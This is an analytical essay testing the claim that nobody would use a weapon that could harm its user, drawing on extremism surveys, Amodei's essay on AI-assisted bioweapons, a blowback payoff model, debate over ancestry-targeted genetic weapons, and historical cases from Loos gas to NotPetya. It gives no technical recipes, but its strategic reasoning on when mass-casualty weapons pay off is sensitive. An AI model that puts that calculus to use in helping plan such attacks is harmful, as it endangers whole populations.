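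Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, argues that the category lumps together people who have little in common except the websites they use. It includes members of the 764 network and some neo-Nazis, and neither group wants everyone dead. Members of 764 blackmail children into producing sexual images, and Clifford says they mostly want sexual gratification, violence and status among their peers. The neo-Nazis want society to collapse so that white supremacists can build something in its place.

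Clifford and Baumgartner disagree about one of the groups, No Lives Matter. Baumgartner describes its aim as "total annihilation" and says its followers, unlike other extremists, don't hope to build a racially pure state afterwards. Clifford classes it as neo-Nazi, and points out that in 2024 it publicly broke with 764 partly because 764 wasn't following neo-Nazi ideology closely enough. Clifford seems to be right, since a group that believed in nothing would be unlikely to quarrel over doctrine. But people who want civilization to collapse and expect to do well afterwards might still use a terrible weapon, especially if they overestimate their chances of surviving. The FBI's figures don't show how many people would accept their own deaths, because the FBI wasn't trying to count them.

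### "Just let them all burn"

The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux, Michael Bang Petersen and Mathias Osmundsen have tried to measure how many ordinary people are drawn to destruction, an attitude they call "need for chaos". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they asked 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark whether they agreed with statements such as "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries." Forty per cent of respondents did not disagree with another statement, about political and social institutions, that ended "just let them all burn". That figure includes anyone who had no opinion either way.

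Arceneaux and colleagues surveyed some 5,000 Americans and concluded in a 2021 paper that about 15 per cent of the US population is drawn to chaos, according to Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*. But PsyPost (2022) reported that the team also thought a considerable fraction of the high scorers don't want destruction for its own sake and instead imagine rebuilding society's institutions without violence.

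Agreement with some of the statements seems mainly to reflect anger at politics. In a Penn State poll about the 2024 election, 31 per cent of people who had recently been to a protest or rally agreed with "just let them all burn", as did 27 per cent of nonvoters and 27 per cent of people who had attended a political rally or campaign event. People who turn out to support a candidate presumably don't want to destroy the office that candidate is running for.

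A University of Delaware survey of 1,600 Americans in February and March 2025, which its designers described in Asia Times (2025), included a more extreme statement. Respondents said whether they fantasized about a natural disaster "wiping out most of humanity" so that a small group could start again. Even in this fantasy some people survive, and the person having it doesn't have to do anything. None of these statements measures whether respondents would kill anyone or die themselves.

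A rough calculation suggests that very few people who give such answers act on them. Fifteen per cent of American adults is about 40 million people, and the FBI had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations of every kind. Even if each investigation concerned a different person among those 40 million, the FBI would be investigating fewer than one in 20,000 of them. The FBI doesn't know about everyone, but it would have to be missing a great many people for "let them all burn" to be a useful sign that someone would act on it.

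Even a reassuring survey would not show that nobody wants to end the world. If one person in a million wanted to, a survey of 5,157 people would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. If it did include one, the researchers could not tell that person from someone who ticked the most extreme box as a joke.

### Wanting it and being able to do it

Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are very unlikely to destroy humanity. With eight billion people alive, they think a few will almost certainly come to see wiping out the human race as a solution to their troubles, but they doubt those people could do it. At present a lone individual would find it much harder than a group would, and nearly all the members of a group would have to want the same thing. People join terrorist groups because of family ties, love affairs or a taste for excitement, but few would help kill everyone for such reasons.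 The group would need a shared ideology, and very few ideologies call for human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood is "extremely low" in the near to medium term, though not zero. A shorter version of the argument, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, adds that every route to such a catastrophe would need several rare circumstances to coincide.

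The motive may also make an attack harder to carry out. Someone driven by despair or delusion would probably struggle to spend years on a difficult project, and anyone who recruits helpers for a plan that would kill them too is likely to approach someone who goes to the police. The known cases mostly fit this pattern. Harris and Klebold's largest bombs did not explode, Bartkus killed nobody else, and Aum's anthrax attacks failed.

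People who wish to destroy civilization seldom have both skill and patience, but Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evidently did. A former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down technological civilization, he worked alone and sent bombs for seventeen years before he was caught. His bombs killed three people. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that ended civilization, though not in order to kill people.

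This objection is a good reason to think the present danger is small, but it doesn't support "nobody would use it", which was supposed to hold even for people who had the weapon. Bostrom accepts that the rarity of people willing to use such a weapon protects us while few actors are capable. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would do it, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for worry. The protection weakens as more people gain the capability, and AI could help them gain it sooner.

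The astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that people who discuss the apocalyptic residual have named it but hardly studied it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he warns that it is not a fixed list of people. Its membership changes, like that of the richest one per cent, so researchers should ask what turns someone into a member. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* similarly describes need for chaos as a state of mind that depends partly on circumstances, such as feeling rejected or losing status, rather than a stable trait. Bostrom also expects that once someone had destroyed a city, others would be more likely to think of doing the same. Even a perfect count of today's omnicidal people would therefore be little help in predicting how many there will be in twenty years.

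Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces many people like Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković worries that the mass surveillance Bostrom considers as a defence could become oppressive enough to create more people like her. Ćirković also thinks that even a weapon that is easy to make would probably need a minimum number of people working together, so persuading some of them to give up might be enough to prevent an attack.

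The worry about surveillance is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for what makes people want to end the world. Asahara, Kaczynski and Bartkus all lived in democracies, though that may only be because dictatorships have little reason to publicize such cases.

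## The case that the harm need not fall on the user

Hardly anyone wants to die along with everyone else, but many more people would kill a great many others if they expected to survive, and some of them have run governments. "Nobody would use it" holds for these people only if premise 1 is true and the harm always comes back to whoever causes it. If users can keep the harm away from their own side, they no longer have a reason to refrain out of fear for themselves.

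### Amodei's best objection

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, discusses motive in unusual detail. Amodei fears that AI models, which his company sells, could guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon. He argues that someone who can release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to release one. AI could give the same ability to people with much less to lose.

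Amodei answers several objections to this and says the best is one he has rarely seen raised. Even if AI models could help with an attack, the people who might benefit from that help may not be inclined to use it. Biological attacks are reasonably likely to infect the perpetrator and are hard to aim at particular people. They also don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work might take months even with an AI's guidance, and most disturbed people don't have the patience. He concedes that "we may simply get lucky". In a footnote he adds that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change.

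Amodei nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection". A disturbed loner's motives can change unpredictably, and some attackers have already used AI models, though not for biological attacks. Ideological terrorists are often willing to put in a lot of time and effort, as the 9/11 hijackers did. The wish to kill as many people as possible will probably arise sooner or later, and however rare it is, "it only has to materialize once". Advances in biology may also allow selective attacks, for example on people of a particular ancestry, which would add a new motive that Amodei calls "very chilling".

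These answers vary in strength. A rare motive has to occur only once, but it has to occur in someone who can carry out the attack and who then succeeds, which is much rarer. The hijackers show that people ready to die can also be patient, but they killed people they saw as enemies, so they are poor evidence that a patient group would also kill its own side. The point about fashions could support either conclusion, since a fashion that has kept murderers away from biology could also lead them to it.

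Most of Amodei's answers don't dispute premise 1. They suggest that someone might accept the risk of infection or fail to think about it. Only his answer about selective attacks removes the risk. It would answer two parts of the objection, "it might infect me" and "I can't aim it", because someone who could aim the harm would aim it away from themselves. The months of work and a preference for guns would still put people off.

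Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he worries that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

### The same actor with a different weapon

A small calculation shows how much depends on premise 1. Suppose that using a weapon would bring its user a gain worth 10 and do harm worth 100 in total. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the user suffers or cares about. Then:

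Payoff to the user = 10 − 100*s*

If all of the harm matters to the user, *s* is 1 and the payoff is −90, so using the weapon would be absurd. If *s* is 0.05, the payoff is +5. Only the weapon differs between the two cases, since the actor is equally rational, wants the same thing, and cares just as little about strangers. People who say that nobody would be stupid enough to use a weapon are therefore relying on a high value of *s*, even though they seem to be relying on other people's good sense.

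The user breaks even when *s* equals the gain divided by the total harm, which is 0.1 here. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to 0.01. So the more destructive a weapon is, the larger the share of the harm its user has to escape, which supports "nobody would use it". For a weapon that could kill most of humanity, even a small share of the harm would outweigh any ordinary gain. But a ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed next week has little left to lose, and might count a small chance of survival as an enormous gain.

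The words "or cares about" also matter. Two rulers could use the same weapon and lose the same number of their own citizens, but *s* would be much lower for a ruler who had a good bunker and didn't care about the public, even without any advance in technology.

### Five ways to escape the harm or accept it

A user has five general ways around the problem of blowback:

1. The victims differ from the user in some way that makes the weapon more dangerous to them.
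2. The user's side has protection that the victims lack.
3. The harm stays within a place or a period of time that the user can avoid.
4. Everyone loses, but the user's rival loses more.
5. The user threatens to release the weapon and never does.

Weapons commonly harm only a limited area, so their users can stay out of reach. The atomic bombs of 1945 fell thousands of miles from the United States, and someone who leaves a bomb in a market can walk away before it explodes. Governments that wanted biological weapons often tried to limit the harm too. Ingesson, in *Biotechnology and hybrid warfare*, notes that most of the pathogens they chose were either treatable or unlikely to spread far where people took basic health precautions. Fear of harming their own side seems to have influenced which pathogens these governments chose without persuading them to give up biological weapons.

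Protecting one's own side is harder. Olvera objects that other people would notice a vaccination programme, which is a strong objection for a country but a weaker one for a sect with a few hundred members. But after an attack, the sect would have to live without the farms, hospitals and power stations that other people used to run. Immunity to the disease wouldn't protect its members from the collapse of the society around them, so *s* could be high even for someone who never fell ill.

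Differences between victims can greatly affect how deadly a disease is. After Europeans reached the Americas, smallpox killed Native Americans at far higher rates than Europeans, many of whom had survived it in childhood. Most of this harm was unplanned. The main scientific dispute about selective weapons is whether anyone could produce such a difference on purpose and rely on it.

### A nuclear weapon in orbit

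A government might accept harm to itself if its rival would suffer more. The best example is a weapon that Russia denies developing. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency says Russia is working on a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. The agency warns that such a weapon could cause the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" belonging to countries and companies around the world. The explosion would harm Russia's satellites too, so one could argue that nobody would be stupid enough to set it off.

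But Russia has much less to lose. According to Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, more than 13,000 satellites operate in low Earth orbit, and most of them belong to American companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion would do 20 units of harm to Russia and 60 to the United States. Counting only its own losses, Russia would be worse off. But the formula above gives no value to harm done to others, and in a war each side wants the other to be harmed. If Russia valued each unit of American loss at more than a third of a unit of its own, it would consider the explosion worthwhile.

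Russia might also have to weigh the effects of the explosion against those of a nuclear war, rather than against peace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), whose title refers to low Earth orbit, traces Soviet and Russian investment in anti-satellite weapons to a wish to keep the country's nuclear deterrent credible. Planners in Moscow have treated destroying American satellites as part of their wider plan for a nuclear war. A government that believed such a war had begun would probably not hold back to protect its own satellites.

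Whether the weapon exists is uncertain. On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia might soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite called "Sputnik-S". Germany's armed forces and foreign intelligence service are among those who believe this, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded" and German officials would not confirm them, according to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026). Russia is a party to the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction in space, and it denied a similar American claim in 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia plans to launch nuclear-armed satellite within year, German media say*. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear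 weapons, told Cole that a detonation was possible but unlikely, and that he didn't think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

If Podvig is right, there may be no such weapon to use. Even so, the intelligence agencies that worry about it evidently don't think the danger to Russia's own satellites rules out its use. But losing satellites is very different from dying. Someone who expects to lose everything will take little comfort from a rival losing more, so accepting harm in order to hurt a rival more is much more plausible when the user would survive.

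### Threats that nobody carries out

A nuclear weapon in orbit might also be useful to a government that never set it off. If a threat works, the user gets the gain without causing any of the harm. In the payoff example, suppose a threat wins the full 10 but has a one in twenty chance of ending in a release, by accident or because the threatener feels forced to carry it out. Even if *s* is 1, the expected harm to the user is only 5, which leaves a payoff of +5, the same as for the well-aimed weapon, even though this one can't be aimed.

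Yelena Biberman, a political scientist, thinks threats of this kind could work with what she calls genetic weapons, meaning genetically engineered biological weapons. In *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021), she presents a choice between revealing such a weapon to deter attack and hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise. States with nuclear weapons already have a deterrent, so she expects them to hide any genetic weapons they develop. States without nuclear weapons, and groups that aren't states, would have more reason to announce theirs. She suggests they might not even need to prove they had one. If the technology were widely available and people remembered COVID-19, saying they were willing to use such a weapon might be enough to deter an attack, provided there were some signs that they meant it.

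Koblentz and Furmanski, who argued that biological weapons make poor deterrents because their effects are unreliable, would presumably disagree. Biberman accepts that this was true of older weapons, but her case depends on her forecast that new technology will make the effects much more certain. Another difficulty is that if a statement alone can frighten people, anyone can make one, and a bluff sounds much like a real threat. After a few bluffs, governments might stop believing any of these threats. But premise 4 would be false if even one government gave way because it wasn't sure.

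Biberman expects that most actors who went beyond threats would attack in secret so they could deny responsibility. The exceptions would be those who wanted to spread terror or take credit for a genocide or the end of the world. She mentions violent racist groups that might hope to start a race war, but thinks their fetish for guns may keep them away from biotechnology. This is close to Amodei's point about military-style fantasies.

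### Could a weapon pick out people by ancestry?

Amodei's example of a selective attack, one aimed at people with specific ancestries, is the kind scientists have the most reason to doubt. Only about 5 to 15 per cent of human genetic variation lies between large groups living on different continents, and the rest lies within those groups. Genetic differences also tend to change gradually from one region to the next, so no sharp line separates one people from another.

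Those percentages are averages, and can't exclude every exception. Pilch, Luster and colleagues (2021) examined the question more directly in *Scientific Risk Assessment of Genetic Weapon Systems*, a year-long assessment of whether China or Russia could develop such a weapon against Americans. They put their findings to a panel of experts from industry and universities. They found that a genetic marker common in one population will usually be present in nearby populations too, because people migrate and have children together. Markers found in only one population tend to be rare even there. An attacker would have to choose between harming many people outside the target group and missing most of the people in it. They concluded that the ethnic diversity of the United States "largely undermines the potential strategic payoff".

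An attacker also couldn't know beforehand whether the weapon would work, since they would have no way to test it on a representative sample of the target population. Pilch and colleagues think this makes such a weapon a risky investment for a government with more predictable ways to attack. Ingesson, who considers ethnic weapons on the scale of whole peoples "extremely improbable", adds that pathogens mutate. A contagious agent that was selective when released might not stay that way, and variants able to infect more kinds of people would have more chances to spread.

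Pilch and colleagues expect some of the technical barriers to weaken over the following 5 to 15 years and beyond. Biberman writes as though targeting ethnic groups were already feasible. Pilch and colleagues have the better case, because the main obstacle they identify is the overlap in ancestry between populations, which better tools can describe more accurately but can't remove.

A weapon could still tempt someone even if it harmed people outside its target group. In the payoff example, the user gains overall whenever *s* is below 0.1, and harm to third parties doesn't raise *s* unless the user cares about them. A government with allies and a mixed population would care a great deal, but a fanatic might not, as long as the fanatic's own people were mostly safe. However, the overlap is usually greatest between neighbouring peoples, and fanatics often hate their neighbours most. In many of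 the ethnic hatreds that have led to massacres, a weapon aimed at ancestry would therefore be especially likely to harm the attacker's own people.

### Why a mistaken belief may be enough

An attacker decides based on their estimate of *s*. Someone who believes it is 0.05, when it is really 1, expects a payoff of +5 and gets −90, while everyone else suffers too. Premise 1 is then true, because the harm reaches the user, but premise 2 is false, because the user didn't know that it would. Aum Shinrikyo's belief that good karma would protect its followers was a mistake of this kind.

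A careful actor would allow for the chance of being wrong. If the targeting either works (*s* = 0.05) or fails completely (*s* = 1), the actor has to be about 95 per cent sure that it works before the expected payoff becomes positive. Hardly any careful person could be that sure of a weapon nobody had properly tested. This is a good reason to expect that most governments would avoid such weapons, and that anyone who did try one would probably be unusually overconfident.

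A racist who believes that humanity is divided into sharply separate races may want to kill the members of one, and will also tend to overestimate how well a weapon could tell the races apart. The genetic evidence that reassures others would not reassure this person, who has already rejected it. Biberman suggests that a genocidal regime might see genetic weapons as a godsend. She recalls Jennifer Doudna's nightmare about CRISPR, the gene-editing technique Doudna helped develop. In it, a colleague asked Doudna to explain the technique to someone who turned out to be Adolf Hitler.

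A false belief that a weapon is selective can explain why someone would attempt an attack, but it doesn't determine whether the attack would kill many people. The weapon might fail by doing almost nothing, or by harming people of every ancestry. The first seems more likely, given how often past attackers have failed, but the second would be a catastrophe.

### What governments have said

Governments have sometimes taken blowback into account. When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that Nixon also thought the weapons had little military value, and hoped that giving them up would soften criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

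Vladimir Putin wrote in 2012 that future weapons based on genetics and other new principles would be comparable to nuclear weapons in their effects but "more 'acceptable'" politically and militarily. Pilch and colleagues say he was apparently calling for Russia to develop such weapons. Biberman treats the passage as a prediction. That fits the wording better, though a head of government who predicts a weapon may also be planning to build it. Pilch and colleagues found no sign that Russia's armed forces were turning research on genetically tailored medicine into weapons. They caution that Russia publishes relatively little and its military laboratories have long been closed to outsiders.

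China has consistently denied any interest in biological weapons, but the US State Department alleges that it had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. Some Chinese officers have written favourably about such weapons. Guo Ji-Wei, a colonel and military medical official, argued in 2006 that biotechnology could allow a "relatively merciful conquest". In 2017 China's National Defence University published a book by a retired general, Zhang Shibo, that discussed "ethnic genetic attacks". Officers often speculate in print about future wars, so these writings are weak evidence of what China's government intends. Pilch and colleagues think China might study genetic weapons mainly out of fear that its own population is vulnerable to them.

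Governments also accuse each other. In 2017 a Venezuelan news outlet quoted Putin as alleging that someone was collecting biological material from ethnic groups all over Russia "purposefully and professionally". Pilch and colleagues regard this as part of a long-running disinformation campaign. They worry that such claims could help justify a real weapons programme in Russia, as the Soviet Union's false allegations about American biological weapons did during the Cold War.

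In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on ways to spread deadly pathogens secretly through migratory birds, bats, reptiles and mosquitoes. The US State Department called the allegations "absurd". According to Biberman, it replied that nobody could control bird migration without also endangering Russia and its neighbours. This is close to arguing that nobody would use such a weapon because it can't be aimed. But danger to Russia would hardly deter a country accused of wanting to harm Russia. The reply works only if the United States cares what happens to the neighbours, which include Ukraine and several of America's NATO allies.

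## What states and individuals did when a weapon could harm them too

In July 1763 Henry Bouquet, a colonel in the British army, told his commander that he would try to infect the Native Americans fighting around Fort Pitt with smallpox, "taking care however not to get the disease myself". People at the fort had already tried this, and historians can't tell whether they infected anyone. Bouquet knew that the disease could harm him. If "nobody would use it" were right, that would have made him drop the idea, but he planned to be careful instead.

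One colonel's case doesn't prove much. But governments have since faced similar choices with gas, disease and malware, and their decisions are the best evidence we have on whether expected blowback stops people from using a weapon.

### British gas at Loos

The British army first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France. The gas reportedly killed seven British soldiers and no Germans.

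Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, describes how this came about. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the attack, had doubted that gas was much use. But the government had ordered him to attack over bad ground without enough guns or shells, and he changed his mind after a demonstration in Cheshire, where chlorine drifted so well that bargemen on the Manchester Ship Canal shouted abuse.

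Haig knew the gas would go wherever the wind took it, so on the morning of the attack he consulted a meteorologist and watched the smoke from an aide's cigarette. Some of the engineers in charge of the gas warned that the wind was too weak and unreliable, but a general overruled them. In places the gas blew back into the British trenches. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* puts the number of British gas casualties at about 2,600, very few of whom died, and Jones says two-thirds were more terrified than badly hurt. Cylinders also burst or leaked among the men, according to an officer's report reproduced in The National Archives' *Gas attack*. The officer blames the resulting casualties on carelessness, since the gas helmets "were most efficient".

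Loos is evidence against premise 3, that everyone able to use such a weapon would care enough to refrain. Haig cared enough to check the wind by looking at cigarette smoke. But the British lost more than 50,000 men at Loos, killed, wounded or missing, and gas accounted for only about one in twenty of them. A general who expects losses on that scale may accept some danger from his own gas, particularly if he won't be exposed to it himself.

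German commanders had also kept using gas after it killed their own men. Before their first big chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, shellfire hit some of their cylinders, and the gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. On one later occasion, their gas reached 1,450 German soldiers and killed 138 of them.

Both armies changed how they used gas. After Loos the British almost never released it to help an infantry attack, and instead used it to wear down German troops in other parts of the line. From 1916 gas shells became the preferred way to deal with the problem of the wind, and according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016), artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas fired in the war. The switch to shells may have been a response to blowback, since shells land far from the people who fire them. But shells also got gas to the enemy when the wind would have blown it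 back, so even a general who cared nothing for his own men would have wanted them.

### Japan's losses in Zhejiang

In 1942 the Japanese army spread cholera and other diseases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and its own troops then advanced into the contaminated area. Tsuneishi (2005) reports in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* that more than 10,000 of these troops fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera.

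Both figures come from a single Japanese medic whom American forces captured in late 1944. He had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the real death toll was higher, because officers commonly lowered unpleasant figures. Tsuneishi writes that all the victims were Japanese soldiers, which is hard to believe given that the cholera was in a populated province. Nobody has a reliable count of the Chinese dead. Other Japanese attacks certainly killed Chinese civilians, including 106 people in Ningbo in 1940.

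Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who ran the programme, had some warning that its weapons could harm Japanese troops. During an attack on Soviet troops in 1939, at least one Japanese soldier caught typhoid from the contaminated liquid and died. But most of Ishii's later attacks infected fewer people than he wanted, and in February 1941 he told a superior that starting an epidemic on purpose was harder than he had once thought. After two years of these failures, he may have stopped worrying that a disease would spread out of control.

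The soldiers who marched into the area probably knew less than Ishii did. Tsuneishi says the only way to prevent another such disaster was to improve communication among the troops. Premise 2 is that everyone able to use a weapon would know it could harm them. In an army, the people who planned the attack may know this while the people it endangers do not.

The general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after Zhejiang, but didn't give them up. It wanted a new weapon that would keep friendly troops safe and do more damage to the enemy. Ishii's unit had one by the end of 1944 and was preparing to supply it in quantity when the war ended. Blowback clearly influenced the choice of weapon, because the army asked for safety, but the army did so only after the losses and also wanted a more damaging weapon.

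### Soviet smallpox

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972. Its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme a few months earlier, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme violated the treaty from the time it came into force in 1975. Its weapons included smallpox, which spreads from person to person and could have reached the Soviet Union's own population.

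*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) offers an explanation based on interviews with former weapons scientists. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to leave their country in far worse condition than the United States. A contagious disease might even things up by killing Americans who had survived the bombs. An ocean separated the two countries, and vaccination protected almost the whole Soviet population against smallpox. A disease that didn't spread would have made more sense against China, which shared a long land border with the Soviet Union, because a contagious one could easily have spread to neighbouring countries where fewer people had been vaccinated.

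If this is right, the planners took blowback into account and chose a different weapon for each enemy. But the scientists weren't senior enough to have seen the war plans, which are still secret, and Zilinskas calls their views "educated conjectures". The range of the weapons also counts against the explanation. Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, says that the aircraft meant to deliver them couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and that researchers found no evidence of a long-range missile for them. The targets would have had to be in Europe and China. Perhaps the planners trusted their vaccine, or expected to get a missile later.

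Perhaps nobody in the Soviet programme had a very clear plan. According to Zilinskas, leading Soviet biologists wanted money for modern genetics, not particularly the weapons themselves, and knew that promising new weapons was the best way to get it from the Politburo. A government can therefore acquire a weapon without anyone having a good reason to use it. So the programme's existence is only weak evidence that Soviet leaders would have used smallpox, and "nobody would use it" may have been true of them.

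The Soviet biological weapons programme killed Soviet citizens. In 1937 a scientist unknowingly caught plague in a laboratory, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox virus from an open-air test infected a scientist on a ship, who carried it back to port, where several people died. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a factory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

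These were accidents, so they count against premise 5, that release could only be deliberate. After two of them, the authorities continued the work but moved it to reduce the danger to the capital or a large city. They moved the institute to an island far from Moscow after the plague deaths, and moved production to Kazakhstan after the anthrax leak.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. It spread by itself between networks and within hours had reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug company Merck. American officials later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States, Britain and other governments blame Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility.

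NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and that oil production continued.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether its planners expected this. If they didn't, premise 2 failed, and if they did and went ahead, premise 3 failed. Russia seems to have suffered only a small share of the damage, and none of it threatened the people who gave the orders. Blowback of that size was unlikely to deter a government that badly wanted to hurt Ukraine.

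Russia's later attacks may have been more careful. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the data-destroying software Russia used during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had stayed within particular Ukrainian networks. Russia may have learned from NotPetya's blowback, but it could equally have wanted to avoid provoking NATO in the middle of a war.

### Why armies didn't use gas in the Second World War

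Retaliation differs from blowback because the harm comes from the victim's weapons instead of the user's own. It is a danger only if the victim can hit back. Premise 1 is about blowback, so restraint out of fear of retaliation doesn't support it.

If fear of blowback had been the main restraint on gas, armies should have been readier to use it in the Second World War than in the First. Both sides used gas in 1915, when it drifted on the wind and blowback was at its worst. By 1939 armies could deliver it with shells and aircraft, which made it much safer for the user, yet they didn't use it on the battlefields of Europe. An advancing army still had to avoid ground it had contaminated, which mattered to Germany in 1940.

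Moral norms don't explain Germany's restraint either. The Nazis murdered over a million people with Zyklon B, a pesticide that gives off cyanide gas, in closed rooms where the gas would not reach the murderers.

Norms had also done little to prevent chemical warfare in the First World War. Britain condemned Germany's use of chlorine at Ypres, but five days later the cabinet told Lord Kitchener, the minister for war, to use "anything he could get invented". *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* lists France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States among the other countries that later used chemical weapons.

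Jones thinks armies avoided gas in the Second World War because other weapons worked better. By his figures, gas caused less than 0.2 per cent of battlefield deaths in the First World War, partly because soldiers soon had good masks. This must be part of the reason. But Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China, so both evidently thought it worth using against people who had few masks. Those people also had no gas to retaliate with, so the two cases fit just as well with the explanation that armies avoided gas because they feared retaliation.

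Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider using gas against German cities, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, arguing that it wouldn't be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve gases that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's experts told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too. Fear of retaliation and doubts about gas's military value seem to have been the main reasons neither side used it against the other.

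Fear of retaliation doesn't reliably stop a state from using a weapon. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme in the First World War, is said to have warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it was certain to win within a year, because by then the Allies would have their own. Germany used it in July 1917, and the Allies had theirs within a year.

Keeping gas to deter an enemy also endangered the side that kept it. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying mustard gas, which the United States had sent in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed more than 80 Allied servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

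### The American renunciation of 1969

The biological weapons that the United States stockpiled before 1969 relied on diseases that seldom pass from person to person. The risk of blowback may have influenced that choice, but as with gas shells, so may the difficulty of controlling the weapon, since a disease that spreads is hard to aim and time even if it never reaches the side that released it.

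Nixon cited uncontrollable consequences when he gave up the whole programme, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a government rejecting a type of weapon because of blowback. But he also had other reasons, including the military and political ones that Koblentz, Furmanski and Biberman describe. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the White House, argued that the United States would be foolish to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Nixon reportedly said in private that the country would never use germs, and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

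Danger to Americans was probably not his main concern, because the weapons he gave up caused non-contagious diseases and were the least likely to harm their user. The better explanation is that these weapons had little military value, and that he thought the United States would lose little from a ban that might restrain other countries.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. People who believe that nobody would use a weapon that harmed its user sometimes cite this as proof.

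People who say nobody would use nuclear weapons because the user would be harmed too are nearly always thinking of retaliation. A single bomb dropped on a distant enemy would do little direct damage to the country that dropped it. A very large attack might, because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests worldwide, including the attacker's own. But scientists didn't publish that idea until the early 1980s, so fear of a nuclear winter can't explain the nearly four decades without nuclear war before then.

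Fear of retaliation can't explain every case of restraint either. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, though neither opponent had any. Some political scientists, notably Nina Tannenwald, put this down to a taboo that made nuclear weapons seem unlike all others. American leaders also worried about how the Soviet Union and China would react, and doubted that a nuclear bomb would be much use against guerrillas. All of these were reasons not to use the weapons, so it is difficult to tell how much each one mattered.

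Nuclear testing is better evidence about blowback itself. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons above ground, many on their own territory, and the fallout drifted over their own citizens. Both governments knew that fallout was dangerous and accepted it for years. In 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued testing underground for decades. Public alarm about fallout was a major reason for the agreement, so blowback changed how they tested. It didn't stop them from building bombs, and by the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 warheads.

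### Farmers and rabbits

Governments and armies answer to many people and act for many reasons. A case involving rabbits is the closest thing to an experiment on how private individuals behave when a disease can't hurt them.

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, released the virus that causes myxomatosis on his estate west of Paris. The disease kills most European rabbits but doesn't harm people, cattle or sheep. He apparently expected the wall around the estate to contain the disease, but it escaped. By the end of 1954 it had killed at least 90 per cent of the wild rabbits in France and reached several other countries, including Britain, where some farmers helped to spread it. Hunters and people who bred rabbits for meat were furious. A court fined Armand-Delille, and grateful farmers and foresters later gave him a medal.

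In New Zealand, farmers asked the government for permission to import a different rabbit disease, and the government refused in July 1997. The next month officials found the disease in the South Island, where somebody had brought it illegally, and farmers were soon spreading it themselves. The government concluded that it couldn't get rid of the disease and made spreading it legal.

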